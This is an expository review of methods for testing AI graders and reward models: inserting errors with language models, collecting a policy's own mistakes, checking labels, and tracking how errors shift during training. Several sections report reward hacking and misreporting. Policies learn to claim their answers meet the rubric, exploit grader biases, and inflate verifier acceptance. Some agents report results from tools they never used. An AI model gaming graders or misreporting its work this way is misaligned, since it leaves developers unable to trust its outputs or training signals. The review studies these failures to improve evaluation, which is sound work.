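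Wang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 17,825 correct translations and a list of 28 error types. They excluded two popular collections because experts had found faulty translations in them. The model chose suitable error types for each statement and wrote a flawed version for each type, about 70,000 in all. Of these, 56,673 were valid Lean. In a separate pass, the same model compared each flawed version with the original and classified the error again. This left 52,521 items, three-quarters of the candidates.

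The team also applied six mechanical edits, such as changing a constant or an exponent, to the same correct translations. Only 58% of the results were valid Lean, compared with about 80% of the language model's. The team then trained a small model on each set to recognise bad translations. On the *FormalRx* test set, the model trained on mechanical edits detected 5% of the errors, and the model trained on the language model's errors detected 84%. The test items came from the language model's pipeline, which gave the second model an advantage, but the size of the difference suggests that the mechanical edits had little in common with the language model's errors. Those errors included confusing "for all" with "there exists".

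A language model can insert many more kinds of error than a program can, and can revise the surrounding text to fit. But developers have to pay for many more model calls, discard some of the results and confirm that the rest are wrong. In *FormalRx*, Lean could confirm only that a flawed statement was well formed, so another model or a human expert had to judge whether its meaning differed from the original's.

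### Errors that undermine a research paper

Xi and colleagues tried the method on much longer texts. They collected 623 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference in 2025 and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write errors that would invalidate the papers' main claims.

GPT-5 produced 9,154 errors and Gemini 4,025. A fresh run of the same model removed about 1% as invalid. It then removed errors that were too easy to find, first by estimating how often a model reviewing the paper would find each one, and then by trying to find them itself. This left 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's. Some of the altered papers then failed to compile into readable documents. The team kept one error per paper from each model's set, which gave 713 paper-error pairs.

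One of the papers is about academics who collude to review each other's work. The conference in the paper's simulation matches reviewers to papers by a similarity score, and bidding for a paper doubles the reviewer's score for it. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1. A bid had originally added about 0.26 at the average similarity in one of the paper's datasets. The altered paper still reports that colluders could get up to 30% of the papers they wanted, which seems unlikely if bids count for so little. Gemini did not find this error when it later reviewed the paper, and Grok 4 found it on its sixth guess.

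The example shows how sophisticated inserted errors can be and how hard they can be to confirm. A careful reader would suspect the result but would have to rerun the simulation to be sure. Still, researchers who checked 58 of the inserted errors accepted 57 as valid. They rejected the other because nobody could have identified it from the paper alone.

Five models then read the altered papers and each listed up to ten suspect passages, with the most serious first. GPT-5 located the most errors (39.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro the fewest (19.8%). The models' first guesses were right only 5% to 9% of the time. Xi and colleagues did not run the same test on the unaltered papers, so they have no false alarm rate, but the limit of ten passages stopped a model from succeeding by flagging everything.

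These were the leading models of late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The filtering also lowered the scores, because it had removed the errors that GPT-5 and Gemini could find. GPT-5 still located 31% of the GPT-5 errors that passed the filter, partly because the final test used a more generous rule for what counted as finding an error. Chance probably contributed too, as it did when OpenAI's contractors tested their bugs on a critic.

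GPT-5's errors were harder for all five models to locate than Gemini's. GPT-5 may write subtler errors, or it may have been better at filtering out its easy ones. Either way, a suite's difficulty depends partly on which model built it, so detection rates may not be comparable if a developer changes the inserting model.

### Imitating mistakes that models really make

For *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) studied natural errors in proofs written in Lean before generating artificial ones. They collected correct and failed proofs by two families of specialised models, DeepSeek-Prover and Gödel-Prover, and had Claude sort the mistakes into types. Common types included misusing a proof command, relying on the wrong assumption and applying a known theorem to the wrong objects. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote new proofs containing mistakes of these types.

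This was one of five strategies in the benchmark, each of which supplied 50 pairs of a correct and an incorrect proof. Another made a single small change to a correct proof, such as swapping two similar assumptions. The third took real failed proofs and added comments that defended the faulty reasoning. For the fourth, Claude wrote long, impressive-looking proofs that did not work, and for the fifth, it answered in Python when the task called for Lean.

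Ulusan and colleagues used a language model for the small changes because it takes some understanding to distinguish edits that alter a proof's meaning from those that only break its syntax. They chose a general-purpose model over a specialised prover so that the errors would not all resemble one prover's failures. In every strategy except the Python one, Lean confirmed that the flawed proof failed, which makes the label about as reliable as a label can be. A filter also removed proofs that failed for trivial reasons, such as a misplaced symbol.

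The benchmark counts a comparison as correct only if the judge prefers the right proof in both orders of presentation, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72% on the Python answers but only 50% on the imitated mistakes and 46% on the small changes. CompassJudger-14B, an open model trained to compare answers, scored 100% on the Python answers, 12% on the imitated mistakes and 2% on the long faulty proofs. It seems to prefer longer proofs. Testing it only on the Python answers would not have revealed these failures.

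Claude's flawed proofs copy the types of mistake that provers make, but not how often provers make them or the kind of proof in which they occur. Claude also wrote these proofs from scratch instead of editing correct ones, so the two proofs in a pair can differ in style and method, and a judge might prefer one for those differences and not because of the error. The small changes avoid that problem, but there is less reason to think they resemble what a prover would do. A developer could combine the strengths of both by inserting a mistake from the catalogue into one of the policy's own correct answers.

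### Generating tests for a particular grader

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organisation RAND that builds a validation suite for any grader and rubric a developer supplies. The tool rewrites sound answers so that they clearly break the rubric. It also creates additional clean controls by making changes that should not affect the grade, such as rewording an answer, adding blank lines, or changing its length but not its content. On two of the three benchmarks where the team tested layout changes, the judges' average scores were lowest on those changes.

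The tool can also edit records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. One model reads the record and plans a series of edits that would make the agent break the rubric. A second model makes the edits one at a time, while a third keeps a summary of the changes so that later messages stay consistent with earlier ones. A fourth model can check the result, and a person can then accept, correct or reject it.

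Reviewers found nothing to correct in the three benchmarks of written answers. In the agent records, which involved harmful requests, they had to change at least one message in 14 of the 16 records meant to break the rubric. Dev and colleagues mostly blame the safety training of GPT-4o, the model that made the edits. Xi and colleagues also ran into occasional refusals from models that would not write false science. A developer whose suite needs dangerous errors may therefore have to write more of them by hand.

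Three of the four judges each detected 14 of the 16 rubric violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 detected 11. With so few records, a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The team kept its samples small partly to limit cost and partly so that people could read every item. Running eight tests on ten answers requires 80 model calls.

### How insertion goes wrong

Sometimes the model that inserts an error also points it out in the text. In the leap-year answer, it might write that the calendar skips the leap day "in every year that ends in 00, ignoring the exception for multiples of 400". A grader can catch that without knowing anything about calendars. Xi and colleagues discarded passages that pointed out their own errors and those that only described a weakness the paper already had.

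A model may also choose a mistake that nobody would make, such as skipping the leap day in years that end in 7. In early trials, Xi and colleagues got many superficial or stylistic errors. In their final instructions, they ruled out typos and misused citations and asked for mistakes that the paper's own authors might realistically have made. Most of the resulting errors were still too easy, so instructions alone are not enough.

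Even a plausible error is easy to spot if the rest of the answer contradicts it. If the leap-year answer had still said that 2000 had a 29 February, a grader could have marked it down for the contradiction without knowing which statement was true. Some builders want such contradictions, as Ben Abacha and colleagues did for their clinical notes. But a suite made only of such items tests careful reading and gives little evidence of whether the grader knows the subject.

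The most damaging failure is a change that doesn't introduce an error. Suppose the model replaces "unless they divide evenly by 400" with "unless their first two digits divide evenly by 4". The two rules are equivalent for four-digit years ending in 00, although they look different. A good grader will accept the answer, and the suite will count this as a missed error.

Experts who reviewed Wang and colleagues' pipeline judged only 78.3% of the insertions correct before filtering. If all the rest had been harmless changes, a perfect grader would have appeared to miss more than a fifth of the errors. After filtering, 98% of 200 checked items had the right label. The filters probably account for much of the improvement, although the two checks measured slightly different things.

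Other changes are errors by one standard and not by another. One model in Farrow and colleagues' study attributed a correct figure about hair-transplant surgery to an invented analysis of more than 15,000 cases. A doctor thought the false evidence might persuade a patient to have the operation. A physiotherapist called it unethical but didn't think it would change the patient's treatment. In a validation suite, the altered answer should fail a rubric criterion about honest sources but still pass one about the accuracy of the figure.

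## Collecting errors from the outputs of the model being trained

Developers who insert errors into answers have to guess what the policy might get wrong. They can avoid guessing by having the policy answer questions and collecting its mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical study of systems that pass each answer through several checks, argues that only these errors are suitable for measuring how often a verifier accepts wrong answers. A verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still accept many of the errors that a particular model tends to make.

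Models differ a great deal in what they get wrong. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had thirteen language models translate the same 484 planning problems from ordinary language into mathematics and code. Each result had to state the decisions to make (the variables), the limits on them (the constraints) and the quantity to maximise or minimise (the objective), and implement these in a program. Experts in operations research, the field that studies such problems, checked all 6,292 results and found errors in about a third. The table gives the share of results with each kind of error for four of the models. One result can have several kinds of error.

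| Model | Objective | Variables | Constraints | Code doesn't match the mathematics | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.4% | 14.3% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.8% | 39.3% | 3.9% | 12.2% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% | 82.0% | 86.6% |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 7.2% | 18.8% | 33.7% | 2.3% | 49.6% |

Qwen3-4B produced 397 of the 675 cases in which the code didn't match the mathematics. DeepSeek-V3.2 never made that mistake, so a developer training it would learn little from these cases, even though they are natural errors.

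### From sampled answers to a suite

The model first answers each of its training questions many times, with the same instructions, length limit and sampling settings as in training, because changing any of these can change its mistakes.

In an invented example, the question is "Why do we only ever see one side of the Moon?" The rubric requires two facts: the Moon turns on its axis once per orbit, and the Earth's gravity slowed its rotation until the two periods matched. A third criterion penalises false statements. Of 32 sampled answers, 26 are sound. Four give a correct explanation but add the false claim that the far side never gets sunlight. One says that the Moon doesn't rotate, and one stops mid-sentence.

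The four answers about sunlight are the most useful, since they meet both factual criteria and a careless grader might give them full marks. The developer might keep only one or two of them, because keeping all four would count a single mistake four times in a small suite. The developer might also record that the error appeared in 4 of 32 answers, since its frequency is needed to weight the results. The claim that the Moon doesn't rotate is a worse mistake and easier to catch. A few such answers are enough to confirm that the grader can catch obvious errors.

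Sampling more answers to the same question adds less information than it seems to. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an answer checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 among eight answers to the same question. If $m$ answers have correlation $\rho$, they are worth about as much as

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. Here that is 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7. Part of the correlation may simply reflect how hard each question was, but a developer with a fixed budget will usually do better to add questions than to add answers.

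The sound answers can serve as clean controls, and they should come from the same questions as the errors. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers per question from each of fifteen models and kept four right and four wrong ones where possible. Their verifiers rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of the questions, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A model makes most of its errors on hard questions, so if the controls come from easy ones, the false alarm rate will look far too low.

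Two sampled answers differ in more than the error, so an expert can make a closer control by correcting only the false sentence in the flawed answer. The flawed version is still unedited output from the policy.

The developer records which version of the policy wrote each answer. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) saved the model's identity, instructions and sampling settings for every output. During training, the record also needs the step number, or nobody can later tell whether an error is still current.

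### Right answers for the wrong reasons

If an answer key or a set of software tests exists, a program can identify the wrong answers in the sample at almost no cost, but it makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected. The audit found that 38.5% were correct, and most of these were in another language, format or notation. In another study, 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were right, so a perfect grader tested on that collection would appear to miss about one error in six.

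Checking results against an answer key also misses some errors. The problems that Li and colleagues used have a known best value, such as the highest possible profit, and earlier benchmarks had mostly counted a result as correct if it matched that value. But a flawed program can match it by luck. Suppose a program that plans a bakery's production leaves out the limit on oven time. On a day when the flour runs out first, the limit makes no difference and the profit comes out right. On a busier day, the same program would plan more bread than the ovens have time to bake.

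ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model trained for this kind of problem, reached the right value 354 times, but 110 of those results (31.1%) still had a structural error. That was the worst rate, compared with 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5. Across all thirteen models, 580 of the 2,084 flawed results had the right value. A developer who checked only the value would have mislabeled these 28%, including many of the subtlest errors, as clean controls.

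### What expert labels cost

Peng and colleagues' benchmark, RuVerBench, shows how much work it takes to label real outputs against a rubric. Each of its 2,458 items pairs one criterion with either a long research report or the record of an AI agent working on a software project. The coding records average about 49,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a short novel. The team removed about 6% of the criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to check, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date attached. They then ran a pilot with several professional annotation teams and kept those that scored over 90%. The hired annotators and an internal group labelled every item separately, and the team settled disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

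All this took about 500 person-hours, or 12 minutes per label, and the two groups still disagreed on 9.6% of the items. Measured against the final labels, people averaged 94.5% balanced accuracy on the research reports and 90.5% on the coding records. The best models did about as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on the reports, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on the coding records. With graders this good, one round of human labelling isn't enough, because the labels would contain about as many mistakes as the grader's judgments.

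The models erred mainly by giving credit for partial evidence or by adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. The three strongest models shared on average only 16% of their errors on reports and 21% on coding records. Developers can therefore find candidates for a suite by looking for answers on which good graders disagree, since those are worth having an expert check.

However, a suite made only of disagreements would leave out every error that all the graders accept, just as a suite of bugs that raters have already caught leaves out the errors they missed. To avoid this, developers can label a random sample of all the policy's answers and add extra cases from the disagreements. If they record each answer's chance of selection, they can weight the results to match what the policy produces. For example, an answer with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten answers.

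Random sampling doesn't help with errors that the experts overlook, but two experts working separately can at least estimate how many there are. Suppose one finds 60 flawed answers, the other finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second expert found two-thirds of the first expert's 60. If the second expert's 50 are also two-thirds of all the flawed answers, the total is 75. The two lists together contain 70, so about five flawed answers are probably still among the clean controls. The true number is likely to be higher, because errors that are hard for one expert to spot tend to be hard for the other.

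### Several errors in one answer

Li and colleagues also inserted 1,266 errors and labeled each as one of 83 precise types, such as making a whole-number variable continuous. For the natural errors, the experts recorded only whether the result was wrong and which of the table's four broad categories applied.

The team chose this level because more specific labels would have taken much longer, and because experts find it hard to agree on the boundary between neighbouring types. Natural errors also come in clusters, and one mistake can cause others. If a model misdescribes a constraint and then writes code that matches the description, it isn't obvious whether to count one error or two. Li and colleagues counted one, and used the code category only for programs that didn't match the answer's own mathematics.

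A developer can reweight the suite's detection rates to match the policy's mix of errors only if those errors are labeled from the same list as the inserted ones. Because the natural errors have only four categories, the detection rates for the 83 types have to be averaged into four. The weighting then won't correct for differences within a category, such as when the policy's constraint errors are mostly subtle and the inserted ones mostly aren't.

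When an answer contains several errors, it is also hard to tell which ones the grader detected. If the grader rejects an answer with a glaring error and a subtle one, it may have detected only the glaring one. If the two errors violate different criteria, a developer can ask the grader for a separate verdict on each criterion. Otherwise, an expert can correct every error except the one being tested, but this takes more work and loses some of the realism that makes natural answers useful.

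### When the policy makes too few errors

Errors are slow to collect from a good policy because it makes few of them. Suppose a policy gives dangerous medical advice once in 2,000 answers. To find 50 examples by random sampling, experts would have to read about 100,000 answers, which would take 20,000 hours at 12 minutes per answer.

Li and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro out of their study for this reason. Both can fail on harder optimisation problems, but experts find those much harder to check. The errors a developer would most like to collect, those a strong model makes on hard questions, are therefore the hardest to confirm.

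Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that collecting errors from a weaker model or an early version of the policy would make a grader look better than it is. Fifteen models answered 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each model also judged answers from all fifteen without an answer key. Errors by weak models were consistently easier to detect. This is the study in which the detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the answering model got stronger. The evidence against using an early version is weaker, because the fifteen were different models and not versions of one policy.

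Another solution is to provoke errors. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), Kamoi, Das and colleagues designed three tasks that would be hard for models but easy for people to check. In one, the model had to write a mathematics problem that met several requirements. In another, it had to check every detail of a claim against a text. In the third, it had to notice that factual questions no longer made sense because GPT-4 had added false details to them. Any mistakes in the responses were the model's own, so they are elicited errors, even though the false details in the questions were inserted.

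The tasks needed only school-level mathematics and facts from Wikipedia, yet GPT-4 made errors in about 62% of its responses and Llama 2 70B in about 80%. Fourteen academics and graduate students labelled 900 responses in about 90 hours, half the time per item that RuVerBench needed, and a second annotator verified each label. On the claim-checking task, experts later caught 95.5% of GPT-4's flawed responses in a small sample, while GPT-4 caught only 7% of them. These models are long out of date, and it is harder to find tasks that are this easy for people but still produce errors in current models.

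Withholding information is a simpler way to cause errors, and the hallucination benchmark PsiloQA used it. A developer could give the model being trained a lease with the page on subletting removed, ask whether the tenant may sublet, and keep any answer that confidently invents a rule. The grader then gets the complete lease, so the label is easy to establish. For AI agents, the missing item can be a tool. Part of the benchmark Plan-RewardBench contains tasks for which the agent's tools are irrelevant or unavailable, and some agents given these tasks report results from a tool they never used.

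In training, though, the policy will normally have the whole lease, so it is more likely to misread the subletting clause or miss an exception two pages later than to make up a rule. An invented rule might be easier to detect because it contradicts the document outright. Before relying on elicited errors, a developer should compare them with at least a small random sample of the policy's ordinary mistakes. The developer should also label the elicited errors in the test suite and report their detection rate separately.

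### Combining natural errors with edits

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Aligning Agents via Planning*) built Plan-RewardBench from records of agents using tools to plan, recover from errors and refuse harmful requests. They ran agents many times on each task, varying the underlying model, the instructions and the amount of randomness, which gave them both good and bad attempts. About 70% of the records are unedited attempts, 22% were edited by a language model, and 8% have errors inserted by rules, such as a dropped constraint or an implausible budget.

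The language model started from high-scoring attempts and changed only what the agent had written, leaving the record of the agent's actions and the tools' replies intact. This let the team fill gaps in the natural set with errors that agents had seldom made. They did not try to make every category the same size. Good examples of failed refusals were rare, and manufacturing more tended to produce weak or artificial cases, so only 51 of the benchmark's 1,171 pairs are of that kind.

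Each pair contains a better attempt and a worse one. Three language models, none of which had written any of the attempts, scored every attempt from 1 to 5, and the team took the median. Large disagreements went to a further review, and the team discarded cases that remained unclear. In many pairs the scores differ by a single point, so the worse attempt is a near miss. The team also balanced the pairs for length so that a judge couldn't rely on picking the longer record. In an audit of 291 pairs, two people agreed well about which attempt was better, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.71 to 0.86. The best judge the team tested chose correctly about 70% of the time.

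Using models to label natural errors is much cheaper than using experts, but the labels are only as accurate as the models. If all three scorers miss a mistake, the flawed attempt can be labeled the better one in its pair, and a judge that detects the mistake is marked wrong. Discarding unclear cases probably also removes some of the subtlest errors. The attempts come from a mixture of models, so a developer who wants on-policy errors would have to repeat the process with attempts from the policy itself.

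### How training could change the mix of errors

A suite made from the policy's own answers starts to go out of date as soon as training begins. A simple calculation shows one reason. Take the earlier example with wrong figures, omitted conditions and unsupported inferences, in which the grader detected 63% of the policy's errors. Out of 100 errors, it accepts 37:

| Error type | Errors | Detection rate | Accepted by the grader | Share of accepted errors |
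|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 20 | 95% | 1 | 3% |
| Omitted condition | 40 | 70% | 12 | 32% |
| Unsupported inference | 40 | 40% | 24 | 65% |

In general, if errors of type $k$ have share $p_k$ and detection rate $d_k$, their share among the accepted errors is

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k(1-d_k)}{\sum_j p_j(1-d_j)}$$

If training removed the errors that the grader caught, and the policy then made its remaining errors in the new proportions, the overall detection rate would fall from 63% to 51%, even though the grader had not changed. Another round of the same selection would lower it to 46%, and further rounds would bring it closer to 40%, the detection rate for the type of error the grader catches least often.

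This illustrates selection and is not a forecast. Training makes penalised answers less likely but doesn't eliminate them, and it may also teach the policy to avoid some errors that the grader accepts. The total number of errors can fall even as the remaining ones get harder to detect. The policy can also learn new kinds of error.

### What happened in real training runs

The small controlled experiments in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) showed the most extreme shift. The verifier accepted 69.5% of the starting model's answers, although only 30.5% were correct. After GRPO training on just 320 sampled answers, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, and 2.2% were correct. Wrong answers rose from 56% to 98% of accepted answers, and all five repetitions shifted in the same direction. The starting model already produced more accepted wrong answers than correct ones, so an ordinary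 policy would probably change more slowly.

Under more realistic conditions, Mahmoud and colleagues found that undeserved credit under GPT-4o-mini rose on science questions as well as medical ones. In science, the share of new credit that all three stronger models rejected rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 19% and 28%. Larger policies didn't help under GPT-4o-mini. On the medical questions, the share for models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters started at about 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, as it did for the smaller model.

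They also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the grader made. In 36.0%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the answer had not stated, and in 29.4%, it accepted a statement that was only related to the right one. The number of wrongly credited criteria grew during training, but these proportions hardly changed.

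That stability is evidence against the simple calculation, which predicts that the errors the grader misses most will gradually become the most common. The policy's errors could still have shifted undetected, because the categories describe the grader's mistakes rather than the policy's. For example, omitted conditions and unsupported inferences could both lead a grader to give credit for something unsaid, so the policy could switch from one to the other without changing the recorded category. The team also trained only one policy in each setting.

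The answers themselves clearly got longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. On the medical questions, this happened even with the stronger grader. Judges who didn't use the rubric rated the answers' factual correctness 0.85 points lower on a seven-point scale than before training. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, so the policy gained more by adding material than it lost by getting some of it wrong. A suite of short answers from the start of training would test the grader on a kind of text the policy no longer writes.

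*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes an error that seems to arise from training itself. As training went on, the policy increasingly stated that its answer met the rubric, even when the answer lacked the derivation or explanation the rubric asked for. The grader could give such answers high scores. The researchers collected training answers from many steps, used keywords to pick out suspicious ones, and had a language model regrade them with instructions to ignore such claims. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. By step 600, all eight answers had full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so the rubric provided no training signal on those questions. A developer would have found few of these claims in answers from the start of training, and might not have thought to insert them into test answers.

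There is also good evidence that the errors did not spread in one case. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small code models on 250 programming tasks, using the roughly three tests per task that came with a popular benchmark. About a hundred additional tests per task revealed which of the passing programs were wrong. The share of undeserved passes was at its long-run level from the first steps. Over 400 steps, it stayed flat in two model families and fell in a third, and it did not grow when training continued to 800 steps. The models had already been writing the same wrong programs before training. Sixteen answers per task from the untrained model predicted fairly well where the undeserved rewards would occur during training (a rank correlation of 0.80).

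The additional tests weren't a perfect reference. Zhang checked all 2,821 undeserved passes in the first family and found that only about 48% of the programs were definitely wrong. The trend over time is still informative because the tests stayed the same throughout.

The most likely explanation for the different results is that the graders have different weaknesses for the policy to exploit. A gap in one task's tests helps the policy only on that task, and a wrong program that passes because of it looks like an honest attempt. But a language model that gives credit for confident claims does so on every question, so a policy that learns to make them can benefit throughout training. Zhang's models were also very small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Rubric graders are more like language model graders than like tests, so developers who use them should expect some change.

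### Updating the suite

Developers often choose a grader before training and don't revisit the choice. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a study of rubric-based training, compared five candidate graders on 40 answers from the untrained policy and used the best one in every experiment. Testing on the policy's own answers is better than testing on another model's, but answers collected before training can't reveal errors that appear later.

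Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They note that nobody has directly measured how much a fixed test understates the errors a policy learns to exploit. *OPD Before RL* comes close to using an updated test, since it re-graded answers from many stages of training, but it found those answers by keyword search and used a language model for the new grades.

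Waiting until the end of training to collect errors may be too late. In one study in their survey, researchers deliberately gave graders eight biases, and policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps. Checks every 25 steps, like those of Mahmoud and colleagues, would have caught even the earliest, but that team could check so often only because models did the checking. At RuVerBench's rate, experts would need 40 hours to label 200 criteria at each checkpoint.

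A workable compromise is to have a panel of strong models re-grade a sample at frequent intervals, and to call in experts when the panel's grades start to diverge from the training grader's. The experts should look first at answers that have just begun to earn high rewards, since training is making those more common. The developer should then add new errors to the suite with their step number and keep the original items, so that it can tell whether a lower detection rate comes from a worse grader or from harder errors.

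## Checking that a constructed wrong answer is wrong and leaves no giveaway

Some attempts to insert an error fail or happen to produce a true statement, so an answer can be labeled wrong when it isn't, even though the developer knows what was changed and why. Even when the labels are correct, a grader can tell flawed answers from sound ones without detecting any errors if the two groups differ in length or style.

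### A generation fault that looked like a finding

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a fault of this kind that several sensible checks missed. The project tested whether language models could tell a faithful answer about a short text from a false one, in Turkish and English. A language model wrote both answers for the Turkish items. GLM-5.2, one of the three judges, picked the faithful answer 96% of the time in English, but only 64% of the time in Turkish when DeepSeek had written the answers.

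Ballı concluded that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's answers in particular, because GLM got all the Turkish answers right when Gemini wrote them instead. The 32-point gap had first appeared with 50 items and was still there with 500. It had seemed to reflect a weakness in Turkish, since a report on an earlier GLM model described training text mostly in Chinese and English.

DeepSeek's answers were almost empty. The program limited its replies to five tokens whether it was judging or writing, which was enough to answer "A" or "B" but not to finish a sentence. Gemini's answers came through separate code without that limit. Of DeepSeek's supposedly false answers, 81.0% were a polite opening such as "of course", cut off in mid-word. Another 12.2% were identical to the faithful answer, and the rest were other fragments. Ballı discovered this only by reading some of the answers. With a 300-token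 limit for writing, 98.8% of the false answers were usable, and GLM's accuracy on them rose to 100%.

Short answers also distorted a real effect. When DeepSeek chose between two copies of the same answer, one with a bullet point in front, it picked the bulleted copy 43% of the time if the answer was one or two words long and 81% of the time if it had at least 16 words. A study that used only the short answers would have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek prefers the copy without the bullet point.

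### What a program can check

In software engineering, a test oracle is a procedure for deciding whether a program's output is correct. Ballı points out that when a rule inserts the errors, such a procedure takes very little work. If the rule adds 3 to the first number in "The bridge has 14 arches", the flawed version must read "The bridge has 17 arches", and a program can compare the two strings. To test this, Ballı applied a number-changing rule to 50 Turkish sentences but deliberately skipped the change in 20 of them. Comparing each sentence with its original identified all 20 with no false alarms.

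A freely written wrong answer has no expected text to compare it with, so someone has to read a two-word answer to find out whether it is a complete wrong answer or the start of a longer one. But programs could have caught more of this fault than Ballı's argument implies. Comparing the two answers would have found the copies, and an average length of 2.1 words, against 46.9 for Gemini's answers, should have raised suspicion. Most model providers also report when a reply was cut off at the length limit.

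Many pipelines fall between these two cases because a language model rewrites one passage of a correct answer. A program can then confirm that only that passage changed. This check is worth doing because models may not make the change at all. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) found that models asked to break a program often returned it unchanged. But comparing strings can't show that the new passage is false. The two versions of the leap-year rule for years ending in 00 used different words but meant the same thing. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model check altered peer reviews and discard any edits that were equivalent to the original text.

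Some edits are hard to label even when it is clear what changed. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries for testing tools that look for made-up citations. One of its rules alters a word or two of a real title, and the permitted changes include removing a hyphen and switching between British and American spelling. Many readers would not call the result a false citation, so if a grader accepts it, the label may be wrong.

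### How false labels change the results

In *HALLMARK*, labels were also wrong much more often when a model wrote entries freely than when entries were made by simple edits to real citations. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to invent papers, but it sometimes recalled real ones. About 12% of its entries were removed after a search of bibliographic databases found that they matched real papers. A later audit of the largest public part of the benchmark found that 23 of the remaining 113 model-written entries (20%) still described real papers, compared with four of the 414 edited entries (1%).

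If a share $e$ of the items labelled as flawed are really sound, the measured detection rate is

$$D' = (1-e)\,d + e f$$

where $d$ is the detection rate on the items that really are flawed and $f$ is the share of the mislabelled items that the grader flags. GPT-5.1, acting as the grader this time, flagged 65.6% of the 90 genuine fakes and 43.5% of the 23 real papers. With the old labels, its detection rate would have been 61%.

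Wrong labels can also change which grader looks better. Of the 27 mislabelled papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 19 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 8. Under the old labels, Sonnet's false alarms would have counted as detections, and Opus would have lost marks for recognising real papers.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items for every combination of model, language and instructions before calculating any statistics. If a share $p$ of the items are faulty, the number needed to see at least one faulty item with probability $C$ is

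$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To be 99% certain of finding at least one faulty item, a reviewer must read 13 items if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are, and 228 if 2% are. Reading 20 items will therefore expose a broken pipeline but could easily miss a few bad labels. Reading also catches only faults that are visible on the page. It won't reveal that a real paper has been labelled as fake unless the reviewer looks the paper up.

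Having a second checker helps less if the two checkers disagree. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects had fixed, then audited the list. A language model rejected 8.5% of the bugs as wrongly recorded. The researchers labelled 100 of the bugs without seeing the model's verdicts. They rejected 12 and the model rejected 17, but both rejected only six of the same bugs. Because the overlap was so small, the team kept every bug. In a validation suite, a developer could instead send disputed items to a third checker and require evidence, such as a source or a failed test.

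### Genuine errors that nobody inserted

An answer assumed to be correct may already contain an error before anyone inserts one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 documents in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. A language model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, wrote them and then inserted five errors into each, 150 in all. Several models reviewed the documents, and a program compared their findings with the list of inserted errors. It counted any finding not on the list as a false positive, even if it was a real mistake in the original document.

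GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, found 38.4% of the inserted errors. On average, only 28.6% of its findings matched an inserted error, but nobody checked how many of the rest identified real errors, so the true precision of its reviews could be much higher. The scoring could also be too generous. A finding needed two points to count as a match and got three for naming the right line, so a reviewer could get credit for a mistaken complaint about that line.

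*PROBE* gives some idea of how misleading it can be to treat a finding as false because it isn't on an incomplete list. Ten models searched the 20 projects for bugs, and at most 8.1% of any model's findings were on the maintainers' list. But when Paina and colleagues asked a panel of other models to demonstrate the reported bugs by running the code, the panel confirmed 84% of the findings that weren't on the list. Large software projects have many unrecorded bugs, so the share of unlisted findings that are real should be far lower for short answers that someone has already checked.

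When a rubric grader fails a clean control, the developer should have an expert read the grader's explanation before counting the failure as a false alarm. If the explanation identifies a real problem, both the clean control and its flawed variant need fixing. The developer should also check which problems the grader reported in the flawed variant. A reported problem that applies equally to the clean control is not evidence that the grader detected the inserted error.

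### Recognising an item without finding its error

Models sometimes label the errors they insert in code, too. *Diff-Based Code Corruption* gives examples from DebugBench, a set of programs into which GPT-4 had inserted bugs. One program sets a variable to "bug introduction", and another has the comment "Here is the bug". A word search can find these labels, but differences in style are harder to spot.

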